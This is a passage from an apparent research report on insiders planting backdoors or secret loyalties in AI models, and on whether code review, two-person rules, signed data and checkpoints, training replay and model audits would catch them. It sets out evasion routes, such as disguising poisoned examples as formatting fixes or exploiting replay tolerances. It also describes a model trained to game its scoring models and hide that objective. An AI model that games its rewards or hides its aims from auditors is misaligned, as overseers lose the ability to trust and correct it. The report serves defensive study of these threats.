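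A contractor who can only label examples therefore cannot plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection, but an employee who controls the random numbers or can write to the weights might be able to, at least in the kinds of model that the proofs cover. An undeclared fine-tuning run that uses ordinary labelled examples should not be able to plant one either, because the limit depends on how the backdoor enters the model, not on whether the lab knew about the run.

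### Ranking the four routes

The largest language models in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, so the evidence about frontier-scale models is indirect for every route. The rankings below are judgements based on the experiments and on how labs usually divide access.

| Route | Access needed (1 = least) | Traces left (1 = fewest) | Evidence from language models (1 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
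| Training code | 1: permission to change shared code | 3: readable code, extra time and memory | 2: chat models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Data order | 2: control of the program that feeds in data, or of its random numbers | 1: a log of the examples used, if the lab keeps one | 4: small classifiers and toy arithmetic |
| Undeclared fine-tuning and a swap | 4: the weights, many chips and release storage | 4: job records, copying and a mismatched file | 1: several experiments on fine-tuning, none on the swap |
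| Direct weight edits | 3: permission to overwrite a checkpoint | 2: a mismatched file, sometimes lower accuracy | 3: a few constructions, with most recent work on images |

Training code deserves the most attention because many engineers can propose changes to it, AI coding agents often write it, and altered loss code has worked on chat models. Undeclared fine-tuning runs come second. They would give an insider the most control over the result, including the chance to test the altered model before swapping it in, but they also require the most access and leave the most records. Direct edits to the weights come third because they require rare skill and have mostly produced narrow effects. Changing the data order leaves the fewest traces, but it comes last because it has so far worked much better for degrading a model than for teaching it a specific behavior.

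## Would code review and two-person rules catch it?

A second engineer who reads a change before it takes effect has a fair chance of noticing altered training code, a smaller chance of noticing a few bad examples in a large dataset, and almost no chance of seeing anything wrong in a file of weights. Even with ordinary code, reviewers in experiments often missed flaws that the researchers considered easy to find. But a lab that enforces review properly can still stop most people from changing its software on their own.

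### From proposal to production

Engineers keep a program's source code in a repository, which stores every version and records who changed what. A reviewed change normally goes through five steps:

1. An engineer proposes the change, and the repository displays a "diff", the lines that differ between the old version and the new one.
2. A second authorised person reads the diff and approves it or asks for corrections.
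3. Automated tests run the changed program and block the change if it fails.
4. A build system turns the approved source into a program that machines can run, and signs a record of what went into it.
5. Before the program starts, the production system checks that record and refuses anything that did not come from approved source.

Without the last two steps, an engineer could get one version approved and run another. Investigators believe Eddie Tipton did this with the lottery program.

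Google built the final check into Borg, the system that runs jobs across its data centres. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024), at least one engineer other than the author has to approve changes to most of the company's code, and the owners of the affected system have to agree. The code is built in a locked-down environment that the engineers requesting the build cannot enter. The build produces a signed certificate listing the source, the settings and a cryptographic hash of the finished program. The hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Borg checks the job against a policy written for that service and won't start a job that doesn't comply, even if the person asking is otherwise allowed to start jobs.

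Launch settings and changes to the policy go through the same review as code. Another process checks running jobs at least once a day. A system like this would have made the XZ Utils backdoor harder to hide, because the released package did not match the public source.

Google allows some exceptions. In an emergency, an engineer can run unreviewed code by giving a reason, and the system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team. Services that cannot reach sensitive data may have looser rules. Google also exempts some "iterative development of machine learning code" from human review before deployment, because such review doesn't suit the work, and uses unnamed "alternative controls" instead. This exemption may cover only experiments, not the code for a final training run. Even so, it applies to the kind of software an insider would most want to change in order to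 alter a model.

Google put the main ideas into SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that any organisation can adopt. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels of rules for source code. Level 1 requires an organisation to keep its code in a version-control system. Level 2 adds a reliable history of every change, and level 3 adds rules that the system enforces automatically. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, a line of development that the organisation has chosen to guard, usually because releases come from it.

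Level 4 also deals with some simple ways around review. The approval has to cover the final version, so an author can't add edits after getting it. It applies only to the branch the reviewer approved, and code that moves to another branch usually needs a new review.

### From missile keys to datasets

The two-person rule comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

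This works because the officers are allowed only a few actions and can see each other take them. An AI lab can easily require a second person, but it is much harder to ensure that this person could recognise a harmful change.

Labs also use a second approval for two purposes. One is to control access, by checking whether a colleague has a good reason to open a file or write to a folder. The other is to check whether the content the colleague wants to put there is sound. Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights serves the first purpose.

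Access approval helps against an employee whose job doesn't involve the weights, but it does little against someone whose job is to change the data or model they want to corrupt. Suppose a post-training researcher asks to add 5,000 coding examples to a fine-tuning set. The manager knows that the project is real and the researcher is qualified, and approves the request. If the researcher has altered 90 of those examples, the dataset is poisoned even though the manager made no mistake.

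Banerjee and Aarne want labs to require more than one person's authorisation to modify a dataset, update a data filter or release a model. Before a release, someone would also independently verify that the model matches an authorised checkpoint. A log would record who approved the model, what tests it had passed and how it was supposed to behave. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify what the second person should examine before signing, which is the hard part for a dataset.

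### What the reviewer sees

Code is the easiest material to review. A change to the function that computes a model's loss might be forty lines long, and a colleague can read all of them. If the change made altered copies of training examples, it would look odd to anyone who knew what the function was for. A small numerical error would be harder to judge, because honest engineers make such errors too.

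A configuration change can be even shorter and give the reviewer less information. One line might raise a data source's share from 2% to 3%, or replace one dataset's location with another's. The reviewer can see the changed line, but its effect depends on the data, which the diff doesn't show. A reviewer may approve the new location without opening any of the million examples stored there.

At 30 seconds an example, reading a million training examples would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, so a reviewer has to take a sample. If 250 of the million examples are altered, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 12,000 examples, which would take 100 hours.

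Sampling works much better when altered examples make up a larger share of the data. Sanderson and colleagues altered about 90 of 24,500 examples, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, which could be impossible with an inductive backdoor because each example looks harmless on its own.

Exploratory research usually gets no review. A researcher may start dozens of runs in a week on a personal branch and throw most of them away. SLSA lets an organisation leave experimental branches unprotected. This is reasonable as long as the results stay there, but a successful experiment may produce a dataset or checkpoint the lab wants to use in its next model. SLSA would require a new review of the code when it moved to a protected branch. A lab would need a similar rule for data and weights, or unreviewed work could enter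 the main model through an experiment.

The person who approves a checkpoint for release sees the least. A human couldn't make sense of a list of changed weights. SLSA requires readable diffs only for plain text and recommends an understandable display for other files. In practice, the approver would see the checkpoint's name and hash, a link to the training job and a page of test scores. The approver can confirm that the file came from the expected job and passed its tests, but can't tell whether the training data was clean.

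A second signature is evidence that a change is safe only to the extent that the signer would have refused a harmful one. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 proposed changes are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 30% of the harmful ones and none of the others. About 7 in 10,000 approved changes are then harmful. If the reviewer rejects only 1% of the harmful ones, as might happen with a large dataset, the rate is about 9.9 in 10,000, though the log still records two names for each approved change.

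### How often reviewers notice a flaw

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how well reviewers at an AI lab catch deliberate tampering. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted ordinary security flaws in short programs and asked software developers to review the code.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 participants, the code allowed SQL injection, in which someone types a command into a form and the database carries it out. The other 66 got code that failed to reject a negative number, which a user could exploit. Both flaws come from not checking what users enter, but SQL injection appears in textbooks, and participants found it about three times as often.

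The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 people found it and 60 still did not. Reviewers at a lab that suspects tampering may likewise fail to find it, even when they know that something is wrong.

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote sensitive user data to a log file and protected passwords with an outdated method. The researchers asked some participants to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

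| Planted flaw | Told to look for security problems? | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative number accepted | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Sensitive data in a log file | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Sensitive data in a log file | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |

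The summary of the 2022 experiment reports the effect of the instruction as an eightfold increase, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who noticed the outdated password protection roughly tripled. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it included only items that applied to the code.

Some participants missed a flaw because they were thinking about how well organised the code was. One, who had not been told to look for security problems, wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This assumption can weaken a two-person rule, because the author may rely on the reviewer while the reviewer relies on someone else. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most companies expect developers to check security during review but do not train them to do it.

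These percentages don't apply directly to a lab. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, while a lab's reviewers know their own systems and can question the author, which should help them. But an insider can disguise a flaw, wait for a busy week and perhaps choose a trusting reviewer. The insider's advantages probably matter more, so the detection rate for well-disguised tampering is likely nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

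### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer notices a disguised fault 30% of the time. If two reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so together they catch it 51% of the time. A third reviewer would raise this to 66%.

Reviewers are rarely independent, however. They may have had the same training, use the same tools and trust the same colleague. For example, a team might be unable to recognise half of all disguised faults, while each member notices any given fault in the other half 60% of the time. Each reviewer would still catch 30% of all the faults on average, but two would catch only 42%, and no number of reviewers from that team could catch more than half. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the rate stays at 30%.

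A reviewer with different knowledge therefore helps a lab more than another member of the same team would. For a change to the loss function, that reviewer might be a security engineer who knows little about the research but habitually asks what each line is for.

Review can also catch a fault without exposing the insider who planted it. A reviewer who spots an error usually asks for a correction, and the author makes it. If an insider can pass off every failed attempt as a mistake, and two independent reviewers together catch 51% of attempts, at least one of three attempts will get through 87% of the time. Review deters people more if the lab records the serious faults it rejects and looks for patterns, though engineers who write more code will appear in that record more often.

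### Collusion and override

Google describes its system as protection against employees "acting alone". Two employees working together can still get a change through if one writes it and the other approves it. An outside party would find it harder to recruit two insiders than one, because each additional recruit may refuse and report the offer, as Tesla's employee did. But it is plausible, since the same Saudi official met both Abouammo and Alzabarah while they worked at Twitter. A lab can make collusion harder by choosing the reviewer at random from the people qualified to judge the change.

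The people who run the review system may be able to bypass a two-person rule alone. SLSA defines an administrator as someone who can alter the recorded history or change the security rules for a whole organisation. It recommends that deleting any of that history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. It also requires evidence that each rule has been continuously in force, so an administrator who turned off the review requirement for ten minutes would leave a gap in the record. This helps only if someone checks the logs and the same administrator cannot edit them.

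Emergency access creates a similar problem. A lab needs to let one person repair a failing service at night without waiting for a colleague's approval, so someone has to check afterwards whether the emergency was real. At xAI, the person who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed an existing review process.

Executives are harder to constrain than administrators because they have authority over the reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to check them, as well as override security controls. An executive could ask one engineer to make a change and another to approve it, give both a plausible business reason, and leave a record that meets every requirement of a two-person rule.

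Volkswagen's emissions fraud has been cited as one precedent for what can happen when powerful people are not accountable. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. This resembles a backdoor with the test as its trigger, except that the car behaved well when the trigger was present. Ordinary code review could not be expected to stop it, because people inside the company wanted the software to work that way. Outside researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

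A two-person rule can constrain an executive only if the second person does not depend on that executive for pay, promotion or permission to speak. The second person might be someone who reports to the board, or an outside assessor with a copy of the logs. They could refuse a suspicious request, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognise one.

### The cost to research

Banerjee and Aarne call the burden of these controls a "productivity tax" and think it discourages companies from adopting them. Waiting for approval may be a bigger burden than the review itself. If a group of 50 researchers starts 500 runs a week and each run takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 125 hours, or about three full-time reviewers, which a frontier lab could easily afford. But if approval takes half a day to arrive, a researcher who used to try one idea in the morning and a better one in the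 afternoon can now try only one a day. Across a whole lab, that could slow progress considerably.

Requiring two signatures on every change could also make each signature weaker evidence that someone checked the change carefully. Engineers under pressure to approve dozens of routine changes without delay have less time to review an important one, and teammates may start approving each other's changes as a courtesy.

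A more practical approach is to leave experiments alone and review decisions about what goes into the main model, such as changes to shared training code, new versions of datasets and the choice of a checkpoint to continue training or release. There are far fewer of these decisions, so a lab could review each one slowly and carefully. But each review would cover more material. A reviewer may face six months of data work at once, and the researchers who could have explained an odd batch may have moved to other projects.

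### When AI writes and reviews the code

AI-written code has made human review much harder to sustain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

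An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Not all of this code needs the same attention, but human review had already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Commercial pressure is also likely to reduce human review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to remove any step that requires waiting for a person.

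Anthropic now has Claude read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. When the company tested the tool on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all reached production, so any review at the time had missed them. This suggests that Claude and human reviewers miss partly different bugs. If Claude also caught a third of the disguised faults that humans miss, adding it to a human who catches 30% would raise the total to 53%. That is a large assumption, because nobody had tried to hide the claude.ai bugs.

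The best argument for AI review is that it makes full coverage affordable. A model can read every line of every change and be told each time to look for security problems, an instruction that made a large difference to the human reviewers. It can also read whole datasets. Reading a million examples of 500 tokens each would cost $500 at a dollar per million tokens, and would take a person years.

Even a weak reviewer can be useful if it checks every example. Suppose 250 examples in a million are altered, and a model that reviews all of them has a 1% chance of detecting each altered one. It would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one. But if it also wrongly flagged one clean example in 1,000, the lab would have to find two or three altered examples among about 1,000 false alarms. The 92% figure also assumes that the model's misses are independent, which they may not be if one method produced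 all the altered examples.

AI reviewers can also be swayed by things that have nothing to do with the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and found that their judgments shifted with the stated author, the wording of the task and earlier verdicts. A lab could hide the author's name and any previous verdict from the reviewing model, which would be hard to do with a human colleague. But ten copies of Claude are likely to share most of their blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate reviewers.

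The problem is worse if the same model wrote the code, because it may miss the same flaws in review that it missed when writing. If an insider has already corrupted that model, it might also approve harmful changes to its successor's training. A lab can reduce this risk by using a reviewer from a different model family or an older model it has more reason to trust, though an older model may not understand the code as well.

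An AI reviewer also does not count as the second person under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human. A change that one engineer's agent writes and an AI model approves therefore does not meet level 4. An organisation can grant an exception to a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software packages, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions fits this description poorly. If that engineer can also edit the reviewing model's instructions, one person controls both of the approvals that the lab has on record.

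Delaney and colleagues propose that labs report how much AI-generated code enters production without human review, and whether AI takes part in decisions such as approving a training run. They also want labs that use a model to monitor other models' code to report what share of known bad behaviour it flags and how often it raises false alarms. A lab could test its human reviewers in the same way, by planting harmless faults in proposed code and datasets and counting how many they find. This would show whether a 30% detection rate is too low or too high an estimate for its own staff.

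## Would data provenance, signed checkpoints and repeatable training catch it?

Good records can show that someone changed a file after the lab approved it, and who approved each version. Re-running part of the training can show whether the recorded data and code produced the weights. Neither would catch an insider who submits poisoned examples through the normal process, because neither tests whether the approved data is harmless. The records would still help investigators afterwards.

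### Hashes, signatures and logs

A lab can fingerprint its data and weights with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte string. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and making a second file with the same hash should be infeasible. Comparing hashes shows that a file has changed, but not what changed or who changed it.

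An insider who can replace both a file and its stored hash leaves no mismatch between them. Digital signatures make this harder. An engineer signs the hash with a private key, and colleagues check the signature with the matching public key. The insider can still alter the file but can't forge the engineer's signature on the new version.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits or deletions. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator with full control of the log could rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside that administrator's control needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

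### One altered file

Suppose a vendor delivers 24,500 fine-tuning examples to a lab on 1 March. A program hashes the file, a data engineer signs the hash, and a log records the vendor, the date and the engineer. On 10 March a colleague removes 500 duplicates and signs the new version. Training starts on 20 March, and an insider wants to alter 90 examples before then.

If the insider overwrites the approved file on 15 March, the training program stops on 20 March because the hash doesn't match. The lab then finds the 90 examples by comparing the file with a clean copy of the 10 March version. Access records may also identify the insider, unless the insider used someone else's account.

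A careful insider would instead create a new version, describe the change as "corrected formatting errors" and sign it. Every check on 20 March would then pass, because the file is the one the insider signed. A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't prove that its content is harmless, even if a second person also signs it.

Six months later, a customer complains that the released model writes insecure code. Investigators can list every dataset version used to train the model, compare each with the one before, and find that a change labelled "formatting" rewrote 90 answers. They can also see whose key signed the change and which other models learned from the same file. Without these records, they might have to search all the training data. But someone has to suspect the model first, which might never happen if the backdoor is narrow.

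The lab could catch this change before training if it checked the description against the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every modification, filter and transformation staff apply to data. If a program made the formatting corrections, a second machine can run the same program on the 10 March version and compare hashes. Simple data processing usually gives the same result every time, so the 90 rewritten answers would cause a mismatch. This doesn't work for edits made by hand, or for examples altered before the lab first hashed the file.

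### Official guidance and write-once storage

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording changes to data in a signed, append-only ledger. Whoever revises a dataset, including fine-tuning and human feedback data, should sign the revision using signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The organisation should verify the database's certificate before a training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

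CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among its intended readers. Frontier labs are not the main audience, but the advice to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives applies to them too. The guide also acknowledges that metadata about where content came from can't establish whether the content is true. Pages crawled from the web have no trusted original to compare with, so hashing them can only show whether they have changed since they were hashed.

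Banerjee and Aarne add write-once storage, which lets people save and read files but not overwrite them, along with copies in several locations and regular re-hashing of every copy. In the example above, write-once storage would have blocked the overwriting on 15 March and preserved the 10 March version for investigators, but it would have accepted the insider's new version like any other. The joint guidance allows for deleting old material that is no longer relevant, which an insider could exploit to destroy the version that would expose a change. A lab could require a second approval for deletions and keep each deleted file's hash.

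Labs need to protect the programs that filter data as well as the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who swaps a good filter for a worse one, and another who corrupts a filter while colleagues are still developing it, perhaps by poisoning the examples it learns from. A hash check would catch the swap but not the corruption, because the corrupted filter would get a valid signature. To catch that, the lab has to run a canary test, which checks how the filter handles known-bad samples.

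A test with planted samples can miss a sabotaged filter if it includes too few samples of each kind of poison. Suppose a working filter catches 990 of 1,000 planted samples, and the lab investigates if the number falls below 970. If only ten samples were of one rare kind, an insider could make the filter ignore that kind without being noticed, because the score would fall no lower than 980. The lab would need plenty of samples of each kind, a separate score for each, and a way to hide the samples from the people who maintain the filter. Before training began, it would also have to remove any planted samples the filter missed.

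### Signing the finished model

In April 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing AI models. According to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, it works with models of any format and size. OpenSSF later turned the signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a project that ties signatures to a login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model against the identity that supposedly signed it. By July 2025 NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites where developers share models, had adopted OMS, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, also wants tamper-proof records of a model's metadata (*Signing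 ML Artifacts*, 2025).

OpenSSF argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. This is also true inside a lab. If the serving team checks the signature before loading the weights, it will notice if someone has replaced the approved checkpoint with a privately fine-tuned copy. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to repeat the check regularly on models already in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

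A valid signature confirms that a model is exactly what the signer signed. If an insider corrupts the weights before signing, the corrupted model still passes every signature check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore overstates the guarantee when it describes a valid signature as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

### Why weights in training have no reference hash

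A released model has one correct hash, which the lab computes when it signs the file. During training, every batch changes the weights, so the hash changes even if nobody has tampered with them. Nobody can work out what the next hash should be without doing the training. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider it much harder to verify weights during training than after it.

A lab can still hash each checkpoint when the program saves it. If engineers restart from that checkpoint a week later, a matching hash shows that nobody edited it in storage. It doesn't show whether someone tampered with the training steps that produced it.

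Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the state of the run at every step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds, but they expect this to require too much storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, while the hashes for all those steps would fit into 3.2 megabytes. A practical compromise is to save a full checkpoint every thousand steps, log the data and settings used in between, and recompute any stretch that someone wants to check.

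### Proof-of-learning and its critics

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this kind of check for other purposes in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A company could use it to prove that it had trained a model someone else claimed, or to check work it had handed to outside machines. The trainer saves periodic checkpoints and lists the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, calls these records a training transcript.

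Jia and colleagues' verifier has to accept any result within a set tolerance, because repeating the same training steps can give slightly different results. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the total. A graphics chip splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently. The small differences this causes grow over many steps.

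*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to exploit the tolerance with false records whose checkpoints were so close together that every step fell within it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this worked only when the verifier's settings were loose, such as allowing the weights to be 10% off after 100 steps. But the team, which included all seven people who had proposed the original method, also devised attacks that needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. The original method re-ran only the largest updates to save effort, so a forger could steer the verifier towards updates that would pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

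Most of this criticism is about faking a training record for less than the cost of training. But the lab has already paid for a genuine run, and an insider needs to hide only a small change in it, so the cost of forgery matters less than how large a change fits within the tolerance.

### Exact replay

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes at higher precision than the finished model needs, rounds after each layer, and records the direction whenever the choice was close. An auditor who repeats the training with those choices gets identical weights, even on a different type of chip. The two sides can then compare hashes, and a single altered example should cause a mismatch.

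The trainer and auditor each store their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree. Each hash above the bottom level combines the hashes below it, up to a single root that covers every checkpoint. If their roots differ, they follow the mismatched hashes down the tree to the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.

Srivastava and colleagues' method reproduced training runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, but they left training across many machines, which frontier labs rely on, to future work. A lab checking its own staff has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can use the same chips and software for the original run and the repeat. Srivastava and colleagues found that fixing the software version and random seed was enough to make runs on a single type of chip repeat exactly.

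Cryptographic proofs of training would not need a trusted auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images with a simplified image model. Their own method took six seconds for a comparable step.

### Testing which data the model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a test that needs no retraining. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. This advantage peaks straight after training and then fades. For each segment of a run, a verifier can take 1% of the examples that the transcript lists and check that the advantage appears at the next checkpoint. This takes so little compute that the verifier can test every segment.

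Choi and colleagues also use the dataset's hash to set the order of the examples. Changing one example reshuffles all of them, which would make it much harder for an insider to damage a model by choosing the order. The trainer still picks a 32-bit number that affects the shuffle, so an insider could try several orders and keep the most damaging, but would need a way to test each one.

The memorisation test can reveal that the model never saw some of the listed data, but it can't detect unlisted data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% more data, all of it computer code, to one segment of a GPT-2 run, the test found nothing unusual. However, the weights had moved further than normal, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. They acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would escape detection, and that the method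 can't yet spot inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap for a lab worried about insiders, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

A lab also can't fix the data order in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data as it trains. The lab could log each attempt and its score and then replay the updates to the weights. But to check that the log was genuine, it would have to repeat the attempts and the grading too.

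### Larger models and costs

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, though most tests trained only about 25 million of them. Its system compares gradients instead of weights, with a tolerance based on honest runs on ten types of chip. It flagged every altered interval it replayed, including some in which the trainer had changed a single token of the input.

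Another test used an attacker who knew the tolerance and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the tolerance allowed. With no check, 86 of 100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded against the new check, while all 100 succeeded against a version of the older, distance-based check when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The new check is a real improvement, but the attacks tried to change individual predictions over 100 steps of training, so they don't show what many small pushes towards a backdoor could achieve over a long training run.

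*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that a lab can catch some crude tampering without replay by monitoring statistics such as the size of each update. But faked runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only replay exposed them.

| Work | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a full audit 1.3 to 1.7 times |
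| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any replay |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, about 25 million of them trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computation when a committee of five checks 5% of a run (an estimate for a million-step run) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining, mostly for a complete reference run |

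None of these models is close to frontier scale, so a lab would have to test the methods on its own systems. Replaying 5% of a $500 million pre-training run once would cost about $25 million, which is large but perhaps affordable. Supervised fine-tuning is far cheaper, and a lab could often afford to replay all of it. That would be useful because fine-tuning data is where an insider has the greatest advantage over an outsider.

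### How many segments to replay

Suppose a lab divides a run into 1,000 segments, an insider has altered 10 of them, and an auditor replays 100 at random. The chance that the auditor misses all 10 is 900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance of replaying at least one. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *s* is the altered share and *k* is the number of segments replayed. The result is 63% because the formula treats each draw as independent, so the same segment can be drawn twice.

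| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of hitting one: 100 replayed | 250 replayed | 500 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that replaying an altered segment always reveals the change. If the tolerance hides it half the time, the 65% falls to about 40%.

Spreading a change across a training run makes an auditor more likely to replay part of it, but can make each part harder to recognise. If an insider scattered 250 undeclared documents at random through a run divided into 1,000 segments, about 220 segments would contain at least one. An auditor who replayed 100 segments would almost certainly replay several of these. Exact replay would expose the extra documents in them, but an approximate comparison might not, because one extra document among millions of words barely changes the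 weights.

An audit that replays a random 10% of segments has a 90% chance of missing a change that an insider confines to one segment. But a concentrated change may cause an unusually large jump in the weights, as it did in Choi and colleagues' experiment. An auditor should therefore replay the segments with the largest jumps as well as a random sample, since Fang and colleagues identified checking only the largest jumps as a mistake.

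Su and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both choose which segments to audit only after the trainer has committed to hashes of the checkpoints, so the trainer can't correct just the segments an auditor will see. Inside a lab, whoever picks the segments must also be someone the insider can't influence. Su and colleagues further require each segment to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. A lab can check this for the whole run by comparing hashes, which takes almost no computation and requires no replay. The check would catch anyone who swapped or edited a checkpoint between segments.

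### Poisoned data in an honest record

A successful replay shows that the declared data and code produced the weights. If the signed dataset contains 90 poisoned examples, the auditor's replay trains on them too and produces the same corrupted model. It also reproduces the effects of a harmful change to the loss function that a colleague approved. To pass a full and exact replay, an insider has to leave the change in the official data or code, where a reviewer might notice it and an investigator can find it later.

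Replaying training is more useful against changes that never enter the official record, such as the altered software that Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say he put on shared machines. If they are right, a failed part of a training run would probably have worked normally when repeated with the approved code on a clean machine, and the team would have had reason to inspect the shared machines much sooner.

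## Would tests of the finished model reveal it?

Testers who have a model's weights have a good chance of finding a simple backdoor, such as a phrase that always produces the same response. They would probably miss a narrow loyalty to someone they had no reason to suspect. What they can do depends on their access:

- With outputs only, they can send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would.
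- With the weights, they can also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request, and compare them with another model's.
- With the weights and the training data, they can also look for the examples that taught the model to misbehave.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem means testers who see only outputs can never rule out every backdoor, but they might still catch the kinds people are likely to plant.

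### A search for a planted objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran this kind of test as a game. One group trained a model to give answers that the scoring models used in training would rate highly, even when those answers served the user badly. They also trained it to hide this. Four other teams, who didn't know what the model had been trained to do, had three days to find out. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four succeeded. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests.

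The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

The game is a good reason to give testers access to more than the model's outputs, but it involved only one model, and only one team had restricted access. We also can't tell from it whether access to the weights or the data mattered more. The teams knew there was something to find, and the objective affected many ordinary answers, which left plenty of evidence. A loyalty that rarely affected an answer would be harder to spot.

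### Questioning a secretly loyal model

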